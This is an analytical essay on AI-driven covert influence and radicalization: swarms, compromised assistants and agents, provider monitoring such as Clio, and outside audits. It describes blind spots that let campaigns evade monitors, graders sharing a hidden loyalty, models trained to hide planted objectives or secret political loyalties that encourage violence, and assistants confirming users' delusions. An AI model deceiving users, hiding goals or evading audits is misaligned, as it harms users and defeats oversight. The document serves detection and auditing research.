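The agency needed employees to write its posts, message followers and find coordinators, and its whole operation cost about $1.25 million a month. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that AI could remove this staffing limit. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond and need little human supervision. One person could run thousands of these accounts across several platforms.

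Such a swarm could make it look as if many unconnected people agree. People are influenced by what others around them seem to think, as in Asch's experiments, and may then spread the view themselves. The accounts would also be harder to detect than older automated ones, which could be identified because they posted the same text at the same time.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of this as a projection that depends on how platforms respond. The Houston case gives some reason to doubt it, because Heart of Texas already had a quarter of a million followers and only about a dozen people came to its rally. Adding fake followers might not have helped. A faked crowd can persuade the first few people to come, but they will see the real turnout when they arrive. AI would have been more useful for the private messages, since a swarm could talk to every interested follower at length and keep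 looking until it found a good coordinator in each city.

There is some evidence on how well AI accounts can pass as people. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. For some comments, another model had first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the user being answered, based on that user's earlier posts. In 43 percent of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor.

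The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the principal investigator.

Users can award a comment a "delta" if it changed their mind, and the accounts reportedly received between 6 and 12 each. If that range held for all of them, between one in eight and one in four comments earned a delta. However, the forum attracts people who want to hear the other side, and a delta doesn't show that the new opinion lasted. The accounts argued one at a time and never asked anyone to do anything, so the experiment is better evidence about concealment than about coordination.

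Real operations still seem to rely heavily on people. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they worked for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them. The Iranian operators published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

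The Latin American staff resemble the coordinators of 2016, who made a foreign operation look local. They had presumably taken an ordinary job, and nothing in the report suggests that ChatGPT recruited or persuaded them. The operators used AI to make the documents and unwitting staff to make the centre look real. The report is OpenAI's own account of operations it caught, so more competent ones may look different.

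Fake accounts that post publicly also leave traces that outsiders can study. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looks for campaigns by combining signs of AI writing across many users, times and topics, instead of judging each message separately. In posts about the 2024 American election, Grimme found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. But genuine activists also post in bursts about the same subject, so they could be mistaken for a campaign, and such mistakes can harm them. In 2018 Facebook removed the page for a protest against a white nationalist rally because an account linked to the agency had helped set it up. The Americans organizing the protest complained that the removal made them look like Russian pawns.

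### One trusted assistant in private

A compromised assistant would have nearly the opposite strengths. Its users have often told it about themselves and already trust it, so it wouldn't need to invent a trauma counsellor or guess their politics from old posts. Researchers outside the company couldn't collect its conversations as they collect tweets. But it would have no crowd to show its users, who can't see one another.

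That matters because people often decide whether to act by looking at who else will. The Houston interviewees had recognized names and groups, including neo-Nazis, among those who said they would attend. Facebook's reminder worked only when it showed users their friends. An assistant could tell a user that hundreds of others are coming, but he might look for some sign of them, and even if he didn't, he would find out on the day whether they had come.

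The seriousness of this obstacle depends on the act. People can vote, write to a politician or boycott a shop alone, so coordinating legal acts like these mostly means choosing a date. An assistant could suggest the same act to a million people in the same week, and none of them would need to know about the others. Each would think it was their own idea or useful advice.

A gathering is much harder because the willing people have to live near each other. The six-step calculation, with its mostly invented shares, left 1,200 people willing to commit an extreme act among 1.2 billion users. A city with 2 million users would have two of them on average. Matching even the dozen people who protested against the Houston centre would require recruits from other cities, who would have to travel to meet strangers on a chatbot's suggestion. A lawful protest would be far easier to organize because many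 more people would be willing to join.

The assistant could also give people roles that fit together, so that each does a harmless-looking part of something larger. This would be the most deceptive form of coordination, and the users who passed along coded messages between chatbot personas in 2025 may have done a trivial version of it. But someone has to notice when a participant is late, confused or having second thoughts. The agency put a local coordinator in charge of its rallies who could do this. If an assistant introduced its users to each other to solve this problem, they could talk and discover what they had in common.

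The two methods could work together. An assistant could direct a receptive user to a group or event that a swarm had already made look popular. A trusted adviser and an apparent crowd would then both influence him, so neither would have to persuade him alone. Combining the methods would also leave a public trail that investigators could follow back to the assistant.

### Agents that can send and buy

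Until recently an assistant could only suggest actions, but personal agents can also carry them out. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta, which owns Facebook, has a competing agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

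No provider is known to have used a personal agent for a covert political campaign. If one did, it could skip persuasion for anything done entirely online. An agent with access to a user's email could write to a politician in the user's name, and one that can make purchases could donate a small amount of the user's money to a cause. Thousands of agents could do so within the same minute. But this would be impersonation or theft rather than mobilization. The message would also appear in the user's sent mail and the payment on their bank statement, and a politician's office that telephoned ten of the senders would learn that none of them knew about the message.

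Agents could have more influence over users who are already sympathetic, like the strong supporters in the petition experiments. An agent could make going to a rally almost as easy as signing a petition by finding the event, checking that the user is free and booking the train. The agency had to wire money to people for posters and costumes, and most people who clicked "attending" stayed home. Some of them might have gone if a train ticket had already been in their inbox, though nobody has tested this.

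An agent that acts on its own initiative can message the user without waiting for a related subject to come up, as the assistant in the eight-week experiment had to, and a suggestion about Saturday's plans would be a natural message to send. But unprompted political suggestions every week would be conspicuous, which limits this advantage.

Access to email and calendars may matter most for what it reveals about other people. An agent can identify a user's ten close friends, and if it also serves some of them, it may know that one is going to a protest. It could truthfully tell the user this, which, judging by the Facebook experiment, would be more persuasive than any argument of its own. Meta is especially well placed to do this because it has both the agent and the record of who is friends with whom. At a direct effect of one extra vote per thousand users, a voting reminder to Muse's first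 10 million accounts would produce about 10,000 votes, before counting any influence on friends.

Agents could also make it easier to get users to act together without seeing one another. They can compare calendars and make bookings so that several willing people arrive at the same place at the same time, while each thinks only about his own trip. That might be all the coordination a lawful rally requires. A violent act would also require telling each person what to do on arrival, and an agent's access to his inbox would not make him more willing to do it.

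## What providers see when they monitor conversations

Conversations with an assistant are private, so normally only the provider can look for a pattern across them. In Houston in 2016, by contrast, anyone in the city could watch the two crowds, and Facebook later searched its own records for the advertisements behind them.

Providers monitor conversations with classifiers, human reviewers and clustering. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as "threat" and "no threat", usually one message or conversation at a time. Reviewers read conversations from accounts that a classifier has flagged. Clustering groups summaries of many conversations by similarity, which shows what large numbers of users are doing.

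### From a flagged message to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small team trained on its rules reviews the conversations and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. At that time it did not report people who were a danger only to themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

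Providers mostly find the problems they search for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2025, while some users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The company did not see how common the disturbing conversations were.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who have to go through millions of messages and can't keep up. A woman it calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

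### Tumbler Ridge

Correctly flagging a user does not always prevent an attack, as the Tumbler Ridge school shooting shows. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* reports that OpenAI's automated systems detected concerning behaviour and the company banned the eighteen-year-old attacker, who then got around the ban. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot was a "trusted confidante, collaborator, and ally".

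According to the article, no arrangement existed for counterterrorism authorities to act on what OpenAI detected. Its author, Michael Varga, developed a product that detects manipulation by AI, so he has an interest in finding existing monitoring inadequate. But the events he describes do show the weakness of a ban, because a banned person can return under a new account and may look like a new user with a clean record.

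By 2026, OpenAI was describing a more flexible rule for contacting the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still requires an "imminent and credible risk" to others, but a case can meet that standard even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

To judge fairly whether the provider should have called the police, which seems obvious in hindsight, one would need to know how many other banned accounts looked just as alarming but led to no harm.

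### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one user in 100,000 is turning dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of both dangerous and harmless users. Among 10 million users, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,900, which is 99,999 people. Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are correct, or about one in a thousand.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

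p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of users who are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous users the test catches, and f is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. Raising s to 100 percent would hardly change the result, because nearly all the flags come from the huge harmless group. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 100,000, instead of one in 100.

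A provider can apply further tests, such as human review, to the people already flagged. The table assumes that each of these tests is also 99 percent accurate.

| Tests failed | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Two | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Three | 97 | 10 | 91% |

This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. The classifier might wrongly flag a novelist's realistic murder scene, and the reviewer, reading the same text, might make the same mistake. With OpenAI's 1.2 billion users, the first test would also produce 12 million flags, and reviewing each for ten minutes would occupy about 1,000 people for a year.

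A provider can raise the score at which its classifier flags someone, but it will then miss more of the users who are dangerous. If it lowers that threshold after a tragedy, the police will visit more people who were only angry or writing fiction.

Counting total flags without identifying users wouldn't reliably reveal a rise in dangerous users either. If their number doubled from 100 to 200, total flags would rise from 100,098 to 100,196, and ordinary random variation is several times larger than that increase.

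### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. The software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups called clusters.
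3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad ones such as writing help down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.
5. Staff explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by language, length of conversation or other features.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio identified the right category 94 percent of the time. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a provider with 100 million conversations a day could analyse them all for about $49,000 daily, which a large company could afford.

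Four safeguards protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of both its first answers and its descriptions of clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information, including anything that could identify a small business or village. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

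In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), outside researchers study how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, commissioned an audit of data it planned to publish. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters and failed. The team linked one cluster to a particular open-source program, however, and Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster.

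When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff see these results. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts revealed a spam operation, which Anthropic banned.

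Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, but flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes.

The spammers were easy to group because they all asked for the same thing. In a covert campaign by the assistant, users would ask about unrelated things, but the replies would be similar. Clio could show that similarity only if somebody had included a question about what the assistant brings up. A crude campaign would then stand out. The assistant in the eight-week experiment mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of conversations, which would be 8,500 in a sample of 250,000. But if a campaign targeted one user in 100,000, the same sample would contain two or three affected conversations,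 too few to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's researchers have also used Clio's methods to study whether Claude disempowers its users, in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

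A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Reality distortion is mild when the AI lets a wrong statistic pass and severe when it confirms a delusion about a government plot. Value judgment distortion is severe when users systematically leave moral questions to the AI, and action distortion is severe when they hand over many of their decisions. The model also rated four circumstances that might increase the danger, listed in the last four rows of the table.

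| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI to function | 1 in 150 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
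| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These are shares of conversations, not of users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if there were 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would involve severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

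In some of the worst cases, Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" in reply to stories of persecution by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and treated technical glitches as proof. Typically the user brought a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did, and the user built on that answer. Claude rarely invented anything itself. Anthropic emphasizes that the users sought these answers and that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction.

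The study therefore measures distortion that happens by accident, but a deliberate campaign could go unnoticed among these cases. About 1,140 conversations in the sample had severe potential for reality distortion. A campaign that raised that number by a tenth would add 114 conversations. Chance would seldom produce such a jump from one week to the next, but a new model or an alarming news story easily could, so the provider might not suspect tampering.

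Disempowerment potential was more common among people who were vulnerable, attached or reliant. This supports the worry that the same people are susceptible to several steps of a radicalization campaign. However, one model rated both the person's state and the disempowerment potential in a single reading, which could exaggerate the link.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users later ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. Both figures are probably too low, since people may never return to tell a chatbot what happened.

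Anthropic would not have spotted the problem from users' ratings. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted a false belief and so had no reason to complain.

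Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New Claude models came out about then, but the rise took months. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talk about can't fully explain it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

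The model's ratings are rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a grader who called everything mild would also be within one level on all but the severe cases. The figures have a bigger gap for radicalization, because the first screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Someone who had already begun talking about attacking people might not be counted at all.

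### Counting political conversations

Anthropic used the same tool to count political conversations before the US elections of November 2026. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. About 0.01 percent asked Claude who or what to vote for, and 0.002 percent broke Anthropic's election rules. The last two figures represent at most about 25 and 5 conversations, so they could easily be off by half.

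The totals depend heavily on the definition of politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which also uses Anthropic's data, puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, a share similar to that of home furnishing.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. An assistant with a covert instruction to influence voters would have had about ten times as many openings per conversation that day as in the October sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Few people know enough about those contests to notice a slanted answer.

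### Changes too slow to flag

A classifier that flags any reply scoring 4 out of 5 for danger won't flag any of a thousand replies that each score 2. Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his Replika companion, and the Finnish teenager used ChatGPT in hundreds of sessions over four months, according to HSToday. A provider that judges each message separately can miss what happens over such periods, and the scripted tests miss it too.

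*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls this blind spot trajectory neglect. It describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider others. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. It also notes that gradual change is often good, as when an assistant helps someone become more confident.

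Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI has begun giving ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognize risks that become clear only gradually. So far the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. A user who slowly came to despise a group of people but never talked about hurting anyone might not trigger them.

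Following an account for months would let a provider compare users with their own past behavior. Someone who has always sworn at politicians is less worrying than someone who started last month, just after he stopped mentioning his friends. The provider could also combine weak evidence. If a sign is twice as common among dangerous users as among harmless ones, seeing it only doubles the odds that a user is dangerous. But ten unrelated signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 1,024, raising a chance of one in 100,000 to about one in 100, and seventeen would make it better than even.

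Warning signs are usually related. A divorce can make a harmless man angry, sleepless and lonely, and a provider that counted these as three independent signs would badly overestimate the danger. Even a long record of his conversations leaves out the rest of his life, so the provider can't tell from it whether the assistant made him lonely or he turned to it because he already was. But the provider could use the record, unlike a single message, to see whether he or the assistant first blamed an enemy for his troubles.

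### The cost in privacy

Sharma and colleagues could not follow users over time because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the study had to use rated conversations to measure the trend. In an appendix, Anthropic writes that it would have to revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research that followed users over time.

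To follow users over time, the provider would have to keep a history of moods, political opinions and personal crises for each account. Nearly all of these records would be about harmless people. Users who knew about the records might stop confiding in the assistant, including some whom a sensible reply could have helped. Governments would also want access. Varga already complains that counterterrorism authorities have no established legal means of obtaining such data.

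A monitoring record that identifies users who are isolated, angry and increasingly dependent on an assistant would help a provider protect them. But an insider who stole the record, or an owner who misused it, could target those users for radicalization without having to search for them.

A provider could reduce the danger by storing a few scores instead of the conversations, deleting the scores after some months, and letting users see their own. There would be less to steal, but reviewers would also have less evidence when a score rose. They might then ban or report someone based on a number they couldn't check.

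### When the provider is the culprit or has been fooled

All of this monitoring depends on the provider wanting to find the problem, because the provider writes the questions, sets the thresholds and decides who sees the results. An owner who had ordered the campaign could leave out the question that would expose it, or read the answers to learn how well it was going.

An honest provider could still miss a campaign run by one of its business customers. In 2024, Anthropic's safety searches covered only some of the traffic from businesses that build on Claude, and left out trusted organizations whose data it had agreed not to retain. Such agreements protect hospitals and law firms, but they would also shield an operator that used its assistant against its users.

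A compromised model could also deceive its provider, because models do most of the reading. Claude summarizes Claude's conversations for Clio, and in the disempowerment study one Claude model graded conversations that users had mostly with other Claude models. If both models had the same hidden loyalty, the grader could describe a slanted reply as balanced. OpenAI also uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for its own models' faults, and those judges would need to be free of any loyalty hidden in the models they check.

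Outsiders can't yet check much of this. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, published by Anthropic, describes how researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Anthropic's data in 2026. They were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they received only finished categories and percentages, which Anthropic's staff had first reviewed, removing or altering a few. Anthropic admits that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The team at Imperial College tested whether the clusters exposed any users but didn't test whether they were accurate.

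## Auditing an assistant whose provider may be at fault

Outsiders can open accounts and talk to an assistant themselves, though they can't read other people's conversations with it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the assistant says, so outsiders could detect it by repeating the same prompts and watching for more politicized answers. Unlike a search of the provider's records, this audit works even if the provider is at fault.

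A single answer is weak evidence, because the way an assistant leans can vary by chance from one day to the next. Auditors therefore compare pairs of answers obtained under conditions that differ in only one respect, such as the date, the user account or the assistant.

### The same question on different days

One person with ordinary accounts can detect a good deal. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups to score the same 40 actions of recent American presidents twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The scores ran from −5 to +5 and rated each action's long-term effect on the country. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, which gave a measure of ordinary chance variation.

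Three changes stood out. Mistral's chatbot became much less confident overnight when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version, which showed in the interface mainly as a renamed option. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on the six days when it also gave a later date for the end of its training data. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became unusually neutral. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14 percent of the actions a score of zero, compared with 2.5 percent or less on other days, and Vasilyev doesn't know why.

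Nothing suggests tampering in any of these cases. Companies often change their models, so a change alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over at least 100 days and also found sudden jumps, some of which Vasilyev describes as unexplained. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked commercial services every hour and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. When the researchers asked the providers Lambda and Nebius AI about suspected changes, neither would give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

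An auditor who finds a jump still has to show that it favours somebody. That requires questions on many subjects and a record of the old answers. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that communities of developers run shared observatories to collect such records. This would also make it harder for a provider to avoid scrutiny by retiring a model, as happened with Grok 3.

### The same question from different people

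A campaign aimed at a few users would not show up in answers to everyone else, so auditors also need to vary who seems to be asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* did this with 7,500 scripted conversations on six systems, in which the user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk. Claude took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in 5 percent or less of its answers to anyone else. The average position did not show this difference, or most of the change between the two versions of Grok. The newer Grok had stopped accommodating liberals and still accommodated conservatives, but the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72 on a scale from 0 to 10, with refusals counted as the midpoint.

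In one reassuring result on radicalization, all six systems condemned Nazism as firmly to a user who sympathized with it as to a neutral one, even under repeated pressure.

But a simulated user who introduces himself in four messages is a poor imitation of someone who has confided in an assistant for a year. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) went a little further by giving each political persona its own ChatGPT account, so that the assistant's memories of them could not mix. AI can also run the accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives each simulated person an age, a city, an education and one of nine political outlooks. Auditors could let such accounts build up months of history, including a divorce or a firing, before comparing answers.

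The provider might recognize the simulated users and treat them well. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them, which researchers helped expose by measuring the exhaust on the road. Auditors could similarly ask real users to donate their conversations, though the most dependent users would probably be the least willing.

### The same question to a trusted assistant

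Comparing an assistant's answers with its earlier ones won't reveal a slant that someone planted before the first test, because all the answers will share it. To detect such a slant, auditors need another assistant as a baseline, preferably an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody else can alter it.

No assistant is perfectly neutral, however. In Vasilyev's study, scores from different chatbots on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, about twice the difference between repeated runs of one chatbot. Only about 4 percent of the time did one chatbot give an action a positive score and another give it a negative one. Comparing an assistant with several unrelated ones would therefore expose a large slant quickly, but a small slant could be mistaken for ordinary variation between assistants. The comparison would also miss a slant that all the assistants shared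 because their companies had trained them on the same slanted material.

### How many conversations an audit needs

In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the altered assistants argued their assigned side in 1.21 conversations per participant, compared with about 0.01 for the unaltered ones. An auditor would look for this kind of difference, which would be obvious to anyone who could compare the two groups.

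An outside auditor has only their own conversations. If an altered assistant raises its subject with probability p in each one, the chance of missing it in all of n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At the covert group's rate of 3.4 percent, an auditor would need 87 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. If the provider altered the assistant for only one account in a thousand and the auditor used a new account for each test, the auditor would need about 88,000.

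| What the auditor looks for | Rate per conversation | Needed if every account is altered | Needed if one in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of basic income | 3.4% | 87 | 88,000 |
| An argument for the assigned side | 1.9% | 160 | 160,000 |
| Any mention, in conversations that offer an opening | 11% | 26 | 27,000 |

The middle row is more realistic, because merely mentioning basic income isn't persuasion. Its 1.9 percent comes from dividing the 1.21 conversations by the roughly 65 that each participant held. The last row shows how much it helps an auditor to suspect the right subject. Asking about jobs and taxes gives the assistant a reason to bring up basic income, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for one to arise.

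These figures are for seeing one example, which would be convincing only if unaltered assistants never argued the assigned side, but they do in about one conversation in 6,500. That hardly matters in an audit of 160 conversations. In an audit of 88,000, though, unaltered accounts would produce about 14 examples by chance, and the 88 conversations with altered accounts would add about two. An auditor who found 16 examples could not tell which two came from altered accounts. With one conversation per account, the audit would need about four million conversations before the excess over the normal count was three times the normal random variation, even if the auditor knew the normal rate exactly.

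Auditing takes much less work if auditors stay with each account for longer. Suppose they open 3,000 accounts, hold 200 conversations with each and investigate any account where the assistant argues the same side three times. They have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered account and almost a 90 percent chance of catching one. The chance that any unaltered account triggers a false alarm is about 1.5 percent. This takes 600,000 conversations, which is a lot for a university but not for a regulator with AI agents.

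The calculation treats conversations as independent, but they may not be. An assistant might wait a month before inserting anything, or stop permanently once a user objects. The calculation also assumes that a judge can recognize an insertion. Velez and colleagues found that their assistant, when told to oppose basic income, often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubt, which a reader could take for balance. The chatbot that sold sponsored books by sounding unenthusiastic about the others would be even harder to catch, because auditors would have to compare the average tone of many replies.

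The rates for an extremist campaign could be higher or lower than for basic income. A culprit who targets lonely, angry users might argue with them every night, and auditors who imitate such users well would encounter the campaign sooner. If the campaign targeted one in ten of the auditors' accounts, 880 conversations would be enough at the 3.4 percent rate.

### What a published system prompt proves

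Publishing a system prompt doesn't prove that the company uses exactly that prompt. xAI, for example, left at least one important line out of Grok's published prompts. Even an accurate prompt doesn't show everything that affects an assistant's behavior. Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, did not change during the week when the model's judgments shifted, so something else in the service presumably caused the shift. A slant from training wouldn't appear in the prompt either.

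If a company publishes its assistant's prompt and also sells direct access to the model, auditors can run the model with that prompt and compare its answers with the product's. A consistent difference would mean that the product contains something the prompt doesn't disclose, perhaps only a search tool or a safety filter. Publishing the prompt also makes lying about it riskier, because users often get chatbots to reveal their real instructions and a mismatch would be awkward to explain.

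### Finding an objective that someone planted

In the best-known audit for an aim planted in training, held at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the automatic grader used in training by exploiting its errors, whether or not this helped the user. The researchers planted this objective partly with invented documents about those errors, then trained the model not to admit having it.

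*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could search the training data and examine the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which failed, could only converse with the model, as would an outsider auditing a provider who won't cooperate. One failure doesn't prove the task impossible, but the teams also knew there was something to find, which real auditors don't know.

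Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with access to the model's internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the agent examined the model's internal activity, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model. The company now uses such agents to help audit its own new models.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 56 models instead of one. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then offered as many as ten guesses about what was wrong. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. On the hardest models to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools.

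Two of the behaviours bear directly on covert radicalization. One set of models secretly encouraged users to become attached to them, and the investigator found this reliably by chatting, because the behaviour appeared in ordinary replies. Another set gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Chatting rarely exposed this, but the investigator found it by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated them.

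That method could reveal whom a campaign was targeting, but outsiders can't use it on most commercial assistants. Surprisingly, tools for examining a model's internals did worse overall than the best ways of prompting it. An auditor with full access may be overwhelmed by the data. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better, though a stronger model under audit might also be better at hiding.

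### Secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the closest laboratory version of the threat so far. Their models behaved like ordinary assistants with nearly everyone. But when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act, including by violence. They did so in about 70 percent of such test conversations, and in at most one in 40 when the user lacked those views.

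The researchers then tried to find the loyalty by conversation alone, varying how much the auditor knew. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew which kind of user triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in 0 to 17 percent of attempts, depending on the model and method. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name.

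The auditor therefore needs a list of people who might benefit from a planted loyalty. With 100 people on the list, 100 kinds of user and 20 conversations for each combination, a complete search would take 200,000 conversations. Auditors could shorten it by starting with the people who had both the access and the motive to plant a loyalty. They would also have to run the same search on a model without a planted loyalty, because some such models gave replies that looked loyal when the prompts were extreme enough.

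Searching the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random training conversations from each mixture and rated how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but a single poisoned example might be enough to start an investigation. A more careful culprit could disguise the data, though, and a culprit who runs the company could refuse to show it.

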